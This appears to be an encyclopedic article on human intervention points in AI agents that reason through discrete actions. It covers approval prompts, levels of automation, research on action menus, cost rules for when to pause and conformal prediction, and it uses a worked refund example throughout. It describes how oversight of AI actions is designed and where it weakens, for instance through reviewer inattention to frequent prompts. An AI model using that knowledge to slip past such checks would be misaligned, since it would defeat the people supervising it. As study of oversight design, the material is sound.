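# Human intervention at decision points in AI reasoning made of discrete actions

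## Reasoning as a series of chosen actions, and where a person can step in

Human intervention at decision points lets a person inspect, approve, correct or replace an AI system's next action while the system is still working on a task. It suits systems that reason by choosing a series of discrete actions from a set of options, such as searching a database, verifying a step, asking the user or giving an answer. Many of these systems are built around a large language model, a program that has learned to continue a text by training on a great deal of text. Businesses connect such models to outside tools and use them to answer customers, write software or do research.

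A decision point is any moment when the system chooses its next action. It is also an intervention point if a person can inspect or change the choice before it takes effect. Designers have to decide which decision points should be intervention points and what the person can do there. They also have to find out whether the person and the system together get better results than either would alone. Much of the vocabulary for these questions comes from engineers who worked on undersea robots in the 1970s.

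### States, actions and policies

The usual mathematical description of step-by-step reasoning is the Markov decision process, a general model of a series of choices in which each choice changes the situation. It has a state (all the information available to the system), a set of actions, a policy (the rule or model that picks an action from the state), a transition (how the action produces the next state) and a reward (a score for how well things are going). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Reasoning easily meets this condition because the state can include the whole history.

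Wang (2025), in *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning*, fills in these parts for a language model that answers a question Q. The state at step t is the question plus the reasoning steps so far:

sₜ = (Q, R₁, …, Rₜ₋₁)

The action aₜ is either the next reasoning step or the final answer. The policy is the language model itself, which assigns each possible next step a probability, π(aₜ | sₜ). The transition only adds the new step to the record, so sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + aₜ. Good steps receive a positive reward, and the correct final answer receives the largest. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total reward.

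The model still writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The probability of a text of three tokens is P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂), and longer texts follow the same pattern. This formula doesn't mark where one thought ends and the next begins, so a chain of thought (the written intermediate reasoning that a model produces before its answer) can run on with no obvious place to stop it. The state-action description adds boundaries by grouping tokens into steps.

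Researchers choose where one action ends and the next begins. Ke, Jiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* that the action may be a single token, a coherent step such as one deduction, or the entire response. This choice greatly affects how a person can intervene. If an answer of 400 tokens contains eight deductions, treating each token as an action gives 400 decision points, and a person could make little sense of any of them. Treating the whole response as the action leaves only one decision point, after the reasoning is over. A person can follow the eight deductions, but the system first needs some way of dividing its work into such steps.

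Ke and colleagues also distinguish between a language model working alone and a system with tools, which matters for deciding when to pause. A model working alone produces its own next state by adding to the existing text. In a system with tools, the outside world also affects the next state. For example, a search returns results that the model did not write, and a payment changes a bank balance. A person can restore the earlier state of a model working alone by deleting a bad sentence, but deleting the line "refund issued" from an agent's record does not bring back the money.

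Even when a reasoning step has changed nothing outside the model, it is better to step in early. Wang compares the chain of thought to a limited memory that can be written to but not erased or overwritten. The model can write that an earlier step was wrong, but the wrong step stays in the state and can influence later choices. A person can prevent this by correcting the step before it enters the record.

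### A refund in six actions

Consider an assistant that handles refund requests for an online shop. Its action set has six members.

| Action | Effect | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Look up order | Reads the order record | Nothing to undo |
| Check policy | Reads the shop's refund rules | Nothing to undo |
| Calculate amount | Works out a sum and adds it to the state | Yes, by calculating again |
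| Ask customer | Sends the customer a question | No; the shop can only send a second message |
| Issue refund | Pays the customer | No, in practice; the shop would have to ask for the money back |
| Close case | Marks the case as finished | Yes; staff can reopen it |

"Reversible" means only that someone can undo the action. A case that the assistant closes by mistake stays closed until somebody notices.

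Suppose a customer bought two lamps at $30 each, paid $10 for delivery, and writes that one lamp arrived broken. The shop's policy is to refund the price of a damaged item, and to refund delivery only if the whole order was damaged, so the right refund is $30. The assistant looks up the order, checks the policy and calculates the amount, but it mistakenly uses the order total and gets $70. The next action it proposes is to issue a $70 refund.

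### The loop

With a person involved, the assistant works through the following cycle.

1. The system reads the state and proposes one action from the action set.
2. It pauses before the action takes effect.
3. The person responds by approving the action, commenting on it, replacing it or stopping the run.
4. The system executes the action that the person has approved or supplied. After a comment it executes nothing and returns to step 1 with the comment in its state.
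5. It adds the action and its result to the state.
6. It repeats the cycle until it has closed the case or the person has stopped it.

When the assistant proposes to pay $70, a person can approve the proposal, which sends the money. They can instead comment ("only one lamp was broken"), which makes the assistant choose again, and it may then recalculate and propose $30. They can also override the proposal by entering $30 themselves, or stop the assistant and leave the case for a member of staff to finish by hand.

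Commenting and overriding can look alike on a screen, but after a comment the policy still makes the choice, and it may misread the comment or give it too little weight. An override takes that one choice away from the policy. If aₜ is the action the system proposes, bₜ the action it executes and oₜ the result, then the next state is sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + bₜ + oₜ. Approval means that bₜ = aₜ, while an override makes bₜ the person's own action. Even after the override here, the $70 from the earlier calculation is still in the state, and a later action may use it.

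The loop needs few new components, because reasoning systems often already have places for this kind of feedback. Ke and colleagues survey systems in which one software component, the verifier, judges a step and another, the refiner, rewrites a faulty step based on that judgment. A person can fill either role, acting as a verifier when approving or refusing a step and as a refiner when overriding it.

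The system does not have to pause at every decision point. The shop could have a fixed rule that every "issue refund" needs an approval prompt, which asks a person to accept or refuse that one action, while order lookups do not. The assistant could also choose to hand a decision to a person, which is called a deferral, for example when it cannot tell which of two orders the customer means. A deferral differs from the action "ask customer", which collects a fact and leaves the decision with the assistant.

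### Approving, monitoring and reviewing afterwards

The loop above requires a person's approval. Many systems give the person less control, and an easy way to distinguish these arrangements is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

If the person must approve the refund, it waits, perhaps overnight, until they answer the prompt. Writers on automation often describe this person as "in the loop".

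If the person monitors and may interrupt, the action goes ahead unless they stop it. The shop might display each refund for ten minutes and then pay it unless an employee objects. This person is "on the loop". This is faster, but it protects the shop only if someone is watching and ten minutes is long enough to understand the case. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating more and more jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do, conditions that make it hard to stay attentive.

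A person who reviews an action afterwards may be unable to undo it. A manager who reads through yesterday's refunds can reopen a case that the assistant closed too soon, but cannot easily recover an overpayment. The manager can still change the rules or the assistant before the next case, but by the definition given earlier, the review is not an intervention point for yesterday's refunds.

A single system can use all of these. The shop might require approval for refunds, let staff interrupt messages to customers, and check a sample of closed cases each week.

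### Levels of automation

These positions come from supervisory control, in which a machine runs on its own for short periods while a person sets its goals, watches it and takes over when necessary. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and did not think anyone could yet build a fully autonomous robot for such demanding work. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, write that this problem led to both the interest in supervisory control and the idea of levels of automation, a range of designs between manual operation and full autonomy. The table paraphrases the condensed list of ten levels that later writers usually reproduce, and adds what each would mean for the lamp refund.

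| Level | What the computer does | The lamp refund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Staff work out and pay the refund |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Lists every possible refund; staff choose and pay |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Shows $30 and $70; staff choose and pay |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Suggests $30; staff decide and pay |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Pays after a member of staff approves |
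| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Pays after ten minutes unless staff object |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Pays and reports the payment |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Pays; staff find out if they ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Pays; reports only the refunds it selects |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Pays without reference to staff |

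Level 5 requires a person's approval, and level 6 lets a person monitor and veto. A person can review afterwards at level 7, but at level 8 only if they ask. At level 9 the computer controls what the reviewer sees, which makes the review much less useful.

The original table was longer and had a narrower purpose than the condensed list suggests. According to Johnson and colleagues, its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", and it set out separately what the human and the computer each did in requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the other party about it. Later researchers stretched the levels to cover whole systems, and Sheridan remarked that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected. The narrower reading is the useful one here because a decision point is very nearly a single decisive step.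 On that reading, it makes little sense to call the refund assistant "a level 5 system", because it might look up orders at level 8 and issue refunds at level 5.

Johnson and colleagues go further and doubt that the levels form a proper scale. If the computer filters the options and the person has no other way of learning what they are, the computer may hold the real power, even though getting the options seems a lesser job than selecting one. In the refund example, if the assistant at level 3 offers $60 and $70, the member of staff can choose freely between them, but both amounts are wrong. Johnson and colleagues also object that the list presents work as a sequence, whereas people and machines in a team often act at the same time. Level 6 assumes that a person is watching while the computer proceeds, yet the original table had no function for stopping the computer.

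Johnson and colleagues support these conceptual arguments with examples rather than experiments. The arguments are strong objections to ranking whole systems by level, but weaker ones to using the levels to label what happens at a single decision point, provided that the designer also asks who chose the options.

### Stages of automation

The condensed list mainly covers who decides and who acts, with little about where the information comes from. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore separated four kinds of function that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Within one system, a designer can automate each function to a different degree, from low to high.

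When the refund assistant looks up the order and reads the policy, it is acquiring information. Calculating the amount is analysis, choosing to refund $70 is selection, and making the payment is implementation. A cautious shop might automate acquisition and analysis almost completely but require a person's approval between selection and implementation.

That seems to put the person where the risk is, but the person approves a sum that rests on two stages nobody has checked. If the assistant looked up the wrong order, $30 may seem reasonable, and the person will not catch the error unless they can also see the order. Parasuraman and colleagues warn more generally that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and can create new demands for coordination. In this case, the member of staff now judges refunds instead of preparing them, which calls for different information and a different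 skill.

### Four measures of how well it works

Suppose the assistant proposes one payment in each of 100 refund cases. Eighty of the amounts are right and 20 are wrong. A staff member reviews all of them.

The catch rate is the share of wrong proposed actions that the reviewer stops. If the reviewer stops 15 of the 20 wrong payments, the catch rate is 75%. Some of the five that get through may result from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough.

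The wrongful override rate is the share of correct proposed actions that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. If the reviewer changes 4 of the 80 correct payments to a wrong amount, the rate is 5%. It should be reported with the catch rate, because a reviewer who stopped every payment would catch every error but might still do a lot of harm.

Joint performance is how well the person and the AI do the task together, measured on the final result. A reviewer who stops a wrong payment may still replace it with another wrong sum. Say the reviewer enters the correct sum in 12 of the 15 cases and a wrong one in the other 3. Then 76 customers receive the right refund because the reviewer left a correct payment alone, and 12 because the reviewer corrected a wrong one. That makes 88 of the 100 customers, so joint performance is 88%.

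Complementarity means that a person and an AI together perform better than either would alone. The assistant would have got 80 cases right without a reviewer, and together they got 88 right. This is complementarity if the member of staff would have got 85 right alone. If the member of staff would have got 92 right alone, the review still improves on the assistant by eight cases, but the shop would serve its customers more accurately without the assistant.

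## How a reasoning process is divided into discrete actions

The refund assistant's six actions were easy to list because the shop's software already offered them. Written reasoning has no such list. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) sorts tasks by this difference. In chess, web navigation and tool use, the rules or the software allow only certain actions. In written reasoning, an action is a thought of one or more tokens, and it can be almost anything.

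Designers can create a menu of actions for written reasoning by splitting each action into a short label, such as "verify", and the text that the model writes under it. Only the label comes from a fixed list. Software can instead label the steps after the model has written freely, but by then the model has already made its choices. For a person to step in before a choice takes effect, the set of actions has to be defined beforehand. Researchers have built such sets in at least four ways, and each lets a person change something different.

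### A fixed menu

Hao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RL of Thoughts*, gave language models the same five actions for every problem:

- **Reason one step:** continue the solution by a single step.
- **Decompose:** split the task into simpler subtasks, do them in order and summarize the results.
- **Debate:** draft several plans, compare them and take one step along the best.
- **Refine:** review and revise the current step.
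- **Terminate:** give the final answer.

A separate neural network, the navigator, picks each action. It has only 2,566 parameters (adjustable numbers) and is not given the problem. Before each choice, the language model scores its own work so far from 1 to 3 on seven points, such as whether the calculation is correct and how close the solution is. These scores make up the state, so there are at most 3⁷ = 2,187 states. From the scores, the navigator estimates how much reward each action will eventually lead to and picks the action with the highest estimate. The chosen action determines the next prompt, and the language model continues from that prompt and then scores its work again.

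Hao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the navigator to choose actions that earn high rewards. After each action, another model that judges intermediate steps scored the result, and this score was the reward. The language model did not change, and the system does not need the judging model after training.

The largest gain was for Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It answered 46.88% correctly with the navigator, compared with 33.48% under the best rival method, repeated asking, which takes the most common of several answers to the same question. Other gains were much smaller. On the MATH problem set, Qwen2.5-14B scored 80.38% with the navigator and 80.04% with repeated asking. Hao and colleagues also ran each question several times and discarded inconsistent runs, so the scores reflect this filtering as well as the menu.

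At each decision point, a person could replace the navigator's choice, for example by selecting "refine" when it has picked "terminate". They could also correct the self-scores. If the model has given a wrong calculation a score of 3 out of 3, lowering that score may lead the navigator to choose differently. A written comment is less reliable. The language model can read a comment such as "only one lamp was broken", but the comment affects the navigator only if it changes one of the seven scores.

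### A menu with transition rules

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R*, used just three actions, "solve", "verify" and "end", and fixed the order in which they can occur:

- After "solve", the next action is always "verify".
- After "verify" with the verdict "incorrect", the next action is "solve".
- After "verify" with the verdict "correct", the next action is "end".

The model receives the problem and all the text so far, and writes each solution and each verification. A small program reduces each verification to "correct" or "incorrect". The rules then determine the next label from that verdict, so only the verdict can change the course of the reasoning.

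Ma and colleagues first trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 3,111 examples. Each example contained one to four attempts at a problem, with a verification after every attempt, and ended with a correct solution. The wrong attempts came from the model's own earlier answers, so that it would learn to recognize the kinds of mistakes it makes. This training raised its score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 51.0% to 81.6%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct last solution then raised it to 84.4%.

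Most of that improvement probably doesn't come from the menu of actions. Ma and colleagues also trained the same model on an equal number of long, free-form chains of thought, and it reached 80.2%, only 1.4 points below the model trained on the three actions. With Llama-3.1-8B, the free-form version scored slightly higher at this stage (51.4% against 49.6%). The result still matters to a designer who wants intervention points, because dividing the reasoning into labelled actions lowered accuracy slightly or not at all.

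The verdict is the obvious thing for a person to change. Suppose the model calculates a refund of $70, verifies it and finds it correct. Without intervention, the model stops there. If a person changes the verdict to "incorrect", the model has to try again. However, the person cannot make it check the shop's policy or ask the customer a question, because the model has no action for either.

### A new set of candidates at every step

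Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DYNAACT*, argue that hand-written actions are often too broad to guide reasoning or too specific to work in other subjects. They divided 24,652 problems into groups and had a language model extract general hints for solving each group, which produced a collection of 40,822 actions. Their system, DynaAct, selects a new set of five from this collection at each step.

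The selection balances usefulness against variety. A small language model converts the state s and each action a into lists of numbers, e(s) and e(a). Training adjusts these lists so that their product, e(s)·e(a), estimates how much the action will help in that state. The system then looks for the set of five with the highest value of

F = 0.9 × usefulness + 0.1 × variety

where usefulness is log Σ exp(e(s)·e(a)), summed over the actions in the set. This formula gives less and less credit for adding similar scores. One action with a score of 2 has a usefulness of 2. Adding another with the same score raises the total to 2.69, and a third raises it to 3.10. Variety measures how far each action is from its nearest neighbour in the set, so two versions of the same hint contribute almost nothing to it. The system starts with an empty set and keeps adding whichever action raises F the most.

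The program then chooses among the five by tree search. For each candidate, it tries out possible continuations of the reasoning and averages how well they turn out. It picks the candidate with the best average, and the language model writes the step.

On MATH-500, DynaAct solved 61.0% of the problems with Llama-3.1-8B. The same model solved 54.2% with rStar, an earlier system that searches over five hand-written actions, and 45.4% with no search. When Zhao and colleagues kept the search but had the language model propose the five candidate actions itself, the score fell to 52.0%, so much of the gain comes from how DynaAct builds the set of candidates. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, DynaAct beat the next-best method by only about half a point.

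A person could select one of the other four candidates, using the search averages as a guide, or write their own hint, since an action here is only a short piece of text that the model follows. The drawback is that DynaAct gives a reviewer five new options to read at every step, whereas someone who knows the five actions in RL of Thoughts can recognize them at a glance. Johnson and colleagues' objection to computers that filter the options also applies, because the person sees only five of more than 40,000 actions and does not know what the system left out.

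### If-then rules written in advance

A language model can also write the whole policy before the work starts. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this for Overcooked-AI, a video game in which two players share a kitchen and score by delivering soups. Its system, Co-π-tree, has six actions, such as "pick up onion" and "deliver soup".

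GPT-4o writes two sets of if-then rules. The first set predicts the other player's next action, and the second uses that prediction to choose the system's own action. For example, a rule may state that a partner holding an onion will put it in a pot. GPT-4o then translates the rules into program code, which plays the game. Afterwards, GPT-4o reads a record of the play, identifies a harmful rule and proposes a repair. The system keeps the new version only if it scores at least as well as the best one so far. After ten rounds the rules are final, and the system plays without using a language model again.

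Zhang and colleagues report that Co-π-tree's average reward was 35.4% above the average of eight other methods, but several of those methods were weak. Over the ten combinations of kitchen and player role, its average was only about 6% above that of the strongest competing method, CausalPlan, which consults a language model during play. Co-π-tree had a clearer advantage in efficiency, making 77.7% fewer language-model queries and taking 97.1% less time to reach a decision than the average of CausalPlan and another system of that kind.

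Changing a rule has a wider effect than an override because the edited rule applies whenever its condition is true. In the refund example, a person could correct the $70 payment for one customer, or add the rule "if only part of the order is damaged, leave out the delivery charge" and correct every similar case. A badly written rule would cause errors in just as many cases.

Zhang and colleagues show a set of rules before and after repair. Under the early rules, a player with empty hands always fetched a dish when a soup was ready, even if another pot still needed onions. Under the repaired rules, the player fetches the dish only when every pot is full. Together with two other repairs, this raised the average score from 160.0 to 186.7. GPT-4o found and made these repairs. Zhang and colleagues argue that people can easily inspect and revise such rules, but their study measured the scores of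 20 volunteers who played the game alongside the system. It did not test whether a person could find or fix a bad rule.

### Seeing and choosing the alternatives

When a model chooses each step from a menu of actions, a reviewer can see which other actions it could have taken. If the refund assistant proposes to pay $70, the reviewer can see that "check policy" and "calculate amount" were also available, and may wonder whether the assistant should have used one of them again. In a free-form chain of thought, the reviewer sees only what the model wrote, not the many other ways it could have continued.

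The reviewer can also select an alternative without having to explain it. Each label is already linked to a prompt or software, so choosing "refine" in RL of Thoughts is enough to start a revision. A reviewer who can tell that a step looks wrong, but not why, can still intervene usefully.

RL of Thoughts and DynaAct can show a reviewer the rejected actions, with an estimate of how good each one was. S2R has no rejected actions to show, because its rules permit only one next label. Co-π-tree's rules show what it would do in every situation they cover. A person can read them before the game begins, which is the practical time to do so because the program acts too quickly for anyone to approve each move.

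### The right action may be missing

A reviewer who picks from a menu can do no better than the best action on it. Hao and colleagues measured the effect of a missing action by removing one at a time and training a new navigator for each shorter menu. Without "decompose", Qwen2.5-7B's score on GPQA fell from 44.64% to 31.92%, below its score with several methods that use no menu. On MATH, the same removal lowered the score by only 1.28 points. A designer who tested only on MATH might have concluded that "decompose" hardly mattered.

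The comparison between DynaAct and rStar supports the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues identified critical steps in the solutions to hard problems, such as a key insight or calculation, and checked how often each system reached them. DynaAct's solutions contained the critical steps 63% of the time, against 47% for rStar, which uses a hand-written menu. DynaAct therefore missed them in more than a third of cases, even though its menu was drawn from 40,822 actions. This evidence is indirect, because a system can also miss a step by carrying out a suitable action badly.

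When no action on the list fits, the simplest remedy is to let the reviewer write a new one. The system may also need an option to hand the decision to a person. Some systems have one, such as HILA, whose three actions are to evaluate, create or defer. A system without this option has to choose another action even when none fits.

### The same label can cover good and bad work

"Calculate amount" was the right action for the refund assistant, but it produced $70 when the answer was $30, so a person's approval of the action's label does not cover the amount it produces.

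Ma and colleagues compared two ways for a model to carry out the action "verify", using the model's first answers to the MATH500 problems. The model can solve the problem again and compare the results, or it can examine the answer without solving the problem again, for instance by checking whether the answer meets the conditions in the question.

| How Qwen2.5-Math-7B verified | Correct answers it accepted | Wrong answers it rejected |
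|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem again | 91.21% | 56.67% |
| Checked without solving again | 82.80% | 68.04% |

Solving the problem again was more accurate overall, but it let through more than 43% of the wrong answers. Ma and colleagues suggest that the earlier solution influences the new one, so the model repeats its mistake. They trained their system on the other method, which rejects more wrong answers but also more correct ones. With either method, the record would show "verify" followed by a verdict. A reviewer who sees only that entry cannot tell which method the model used, and so cannot judge how far to trust the verdict.

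### How large an action should be

The designer also decides how much work goes into one action. Suppose a system writes a program of 40 lines with an error in line 7. A reviewer needs one minute at each pause to work out what the system is doing, and six seconds to read each line. In the table, the reviewer notices the error as soon as it appears, and the review time covers the whole program without any repairs.

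| Lines in one action | Pauses | Total review time | Lines to search for the error | Lines written before the reviewer sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 5 minutes | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 minutes | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 40 | 44 minutes | 1 | 7 |

Small actions let the reviewer locate an error and stop it before the system builds on it. They also require more reviews, and the reviewer spends most of the 44 minutes in the last row getting oriented. Large actions save that time, but the reviewer has more to search and the system may have more to redo. Very small actions can also hide an error. For example, "add the price of the lamps" and "add the delivery charge" both look reasonable, and the reviewer can see the mistake only by comparing the total with the policy.

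Actions in the same set can cover very different amounts of reasoning. In RL of Thoughts, "reason one step" produces a single step, while "decompose" completes a series of subtasks before the navigator chooses again. In S2R, "solve" is an entire attempt at the problem, so a person who sees the verdict "incorrect" learns that the solution contains a mistake but not where it is. The number of pauses is therefore a poor measure of how closely a person can supervise the work.

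### An early test with people

Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, compared three assistants that used the same language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to analyse data. They differed in how they divided the work:

- **Conversational** wrote and ran code for the whole task, after which the person could ask for changes.
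- **Stepwise** took one small goal at a time. It listed its assumptions, let the person edit them, and then wrote and ran the code for that goal.
- **Phasewise** covered the whole task in three phases: assumptions about the data, a plan, and the code. The person could edit each phase before the next one began.

Eighteen people who regularly analysed data with Python did two tasks with each of the three assistants. One task was to find a brand's five highest-rated products in a shop's records. Kazemitabaar and colleagues had chosen and altered the tasks so that each contained two traps, and every assistant failed every task in ten trial runs without human help. The participants knew that their job was to find the mistakes. If they declared a task finished while an error remained, the experimenter gave them a hint.

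| | Conversational | Stepwise | Phasewise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks not completed, out of 36 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Hints needed | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Average time on completed tasks | 543 seconds | 588 seconds | 658 seconds |

Neither the hints nor the times differed significantly between the assistants, and there were too few unfinished tasks to compare. The times are also only a rough guide, because participants were thinking aloud as they worked. Participants' impressions differed more. They felt more in control with Stepwise and Phasewise than with Conversational, and found it easier to check the work and step in when something was wrong. They also found Phasewise more overwhelming than Conversational, which fits with how much it displayed at once.

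The extra intervention points made people feel more in control without clearly making them better at catching errors. In 31 of the 108 attempts, participants thought they had finished when an error remained. One participant felt less need to validate the result in Stepwise because they had already inspected each step. Stepwise could still have a small benefit, since participants needed the fewest hints with it and a study of 18 people is too small to detect a modest difference. Kazemitabaar and colleagues write that future work should measure people's actual control as well as their feeling of control.

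The study does not isolate the effect of action size. Unlike Conversational, Stepwise and Phasewise let people edit the code directly and ask side questions about the data, and either feature could have made people feel more in control. The assistant was also wrong at first in every task, and people may pay less attention when they review a system that is usually right.

Participants described some drawbacks of small actions that the timings do not show. Several disliked not knowing what Stepwise would do next, and some wanted to see a result before correcting anything. Frequent pauses can also make people commit to a choice before they understand its consequences. When participants using either new assistant edited an early part of the work, the system regenerated everything after it and discarded their later edits, so some avoided making early corrections. Others preferred to write a request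 in their own words.

Since then, experiments with RL of Thoughts, S2R and DynaAct have shown how menus affect a model's accuracy when it works alone, and the Co-π-tree study has shown how well people play beside a system that follows rules. None of these experiments varied how often a person could step in, so they do not change the 2024 findings on action size.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the assistant first attempts the whole task without interruption, then lets the person go back through the steps in detail. This suits data analysis, where code is easy to rerun. The refund assistant could prepare a case in the same way, but it would have to stop before making the payment.

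## Deciding which choices to put before a person

A simple rule is for the refund assistant to pause before every payment. It could instead pause at every action, when its confidence is low, or when a second model flags the action.

| Pause | What happens in the shop | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| At every action | Staff approve order lookups as well as payments | Most prompts concern harmless actions |
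| At irreversible or costly actions | Staff approve payments and messages to customers | Staff also review all the routine payments |
| When confidence is low | Staff see the payments that the assistant rates as doubtful | The assistant may be confident about the wrong $70 |
| When a second model flags the action | Staff see the payments that a separate checker finds suspicious | The checker can miss errors and flag good payments |

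Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, started with a rule close to the first row. By default, it asked for approval before every file write and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and warns that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Most prompts therefore interrupted someone without changing what the assistant did. The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that users were inattentive, since most of the proposed actions may have been fine.

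### When a pause is worth its cost

A pause is worthwhile if the losses it prevents are greater than the cost of the review plus the losses from wrongful overrides. The calculation needs six quantities:

- p, the chance that the proposed action is wrong
- d, the reviewer's catch rate
- L, the loss avoided when a right action replaces a wrong one
- c, the cost of one review
- f, the wrongful override rate
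- M, the loss when the reviewer replaces a right action with a wrong one

Without a pause, the expected loss is p·L. With a pause, the shop pays c for the review, still loses L whenever the reviewer misses an error, and loses M whenever the reviewer spoils a right action. The expected loss is then c + p·(1−d)·L + (1−p)·f·M. Pausing is cheaper when

p·L > c + p·(1−d)·L + (1−p)·f·M

Subtracting p·(1−d)·L from both sides gives the cost rule:

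**Pause when p·d·L > c + (1−p)·f·M**

Suppose 5% of the assistant's payments are wrong and each wrong payment costs the shop $200. Each review costs $3 in staff time, and the reviewer spoils 2% of the right payments, at a loss of $20 each. If the reviewer catches 80% of the wrong payments, a review prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × $200 = $8 and costs an average of $3 + 0.95 × 0.02 × $20 = $3.38, so the assistant should pause for review. If the reviewer catches only 14%, a review prevents an average loss of $1.40 and still costs $3.38, so the assistant should not pause.

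With these figures, the review pays for itself only if the reviewer catches more than about 34% of errors. The rule also gives the lowest chance of error that justifies pausing a payment for review. That threshold is about 2% for a reviewer who catches 80% of errors and about 12% for one who catches 14%.

The rule assumes that the reviewer replaces every wrong action they stop with a right one. In the earlier example of 100 refunds, the reviewer stopped 15 wrong payments but entered the correct sum for only 12 of them. If that 80% success rate applied here, and a wrong replacement cost as much as the original error, the gain would fall from $8 to $6.40, which would still make the pause worthwhile.

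None of the six quantities is fixed. The cost of an interruption depends on when it comes, as *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes from earlier research on people at work. The reviewer's decisions also depend on what the system shows. For example, a doctor may rely more on an AI diagnosis if the screen shows high confidence, which would change both d and f. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) includes both effects in its calculation of the total loss by letting the cost of asking vary from case to case and treating the choice of what to show as part of the design.

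The number of pauses probably matters too. If extra prompts make staff less attentive, each new pause means they catch fewer errors at all the others. A designer who considers each action separately will miss this effect and add too many pauses.

### Asking a question only when the answer is worth it

The cost rule is a form of an older idea in decision theory, the value of information, which compares the benefit of learning something before acting with the cost of finding it out. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the questions that a language model asks its user. The model estimates how likely each possible answer is and how much that answer would improve its choice of action. It asks only if the expected improvement exceeds the cost of asking.

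Suppose the refund assistant is 70% sure which of two orders a customer means, and refunding the wrong one would cost $50. Refunding the likelier order without asking has an expected loss of 0.3 × $50 = $15. If the customer's answer would remove the doubt and asking costs $3 in time and annoyance, the assistant should ask. If it is 98% sure, the expected loss is only $1, and it should issue the refund without asking.

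Dong and colleagues tested this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The other methods included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold, which the researchers had to tune for each task. In one test, the model guessed animals and diagnosed illnesses, and a correct diagnosis scored ten times as much as a correct animal. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the new method scored 14.14 and the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. A confidence threshold treats an animal guess and an equally uncertain diagnosis alike, even though the value of information is higher for the diagnosis.

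### How well a system knows when it is wrong

The cost rule and the value of information both need a good estimate of the chance of error. Recent evidence is discouraging about the most obvious source, the system's own stated confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) examined four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently predict errors better than a simple baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all the steps hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs. A system that pauses for a person only when its confidence falls below a fixed threshold could therefore pause too rarely in the later steps.

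Confidence is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate, so that 95% of actions with 95% confidence are right. Lin and colleagues show that even calibrated confidence in each step is not enough to tell how often the whole run will succeed. If each step in a ten-step run has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, about 60% of runs will contain no error (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). If all the errors fall in the same 5% of runs, 95% will contain none. In the real runs that Lin and colleagues studied, errors at different steps were related, so multiplying the step probabilities would give the wrong success rate.

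### Conformal prediction over a menu of actions

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases to turn a model's scores into a set of options with a known chance of including the right one. It does not require the scores to be accurate measures of confidence. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used it to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do next. Much of the later work on this kind of pause grew out of the paper's system, KnowNo.

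In KnowNo, a language model writes four possible next actions at each decision point, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model assigns each option a probability, and the options whose probability reaches a threshold form the prediction set. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from calibration. Ren and colleagues collected 400 scenarios and labelled the right option in each, which took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks. For each scenario they calculated a score:

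score = 1 − the probability that the model gave to the right option

A high score means the model gave the right option little probability. Suppose the designer wants the set to contain the right option 85% of the time. The basic method sorts the 400 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 341st (401 × 0.85, rounded up). If that score is 0.80, at least 341 of the right options had a probability of 0.20 or more, and 0.20 becomes the threshold. To allow for an unlucky sample of calibration scenarios, Ren and colleagues then lower the threshold slightly, which lets more options into the set.

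Suppose the refund assistant uses this threshold of 0.20 with a shorter menu.

| Option | Probability | In the prediction set? |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $30 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Refund $70 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Ask customer | 0.10 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.05 | No |

Two options remain, so the assistant asks a member of staff to choose between $30 and $70. If the shop had accepted a lower success rate, the threshold might have been 0.35. Only the $30 refund would then have remained, and the assistant would have paid it without asking. A higher target success rate lowers the threshold, which makes the sets larger and the questions more frequent.

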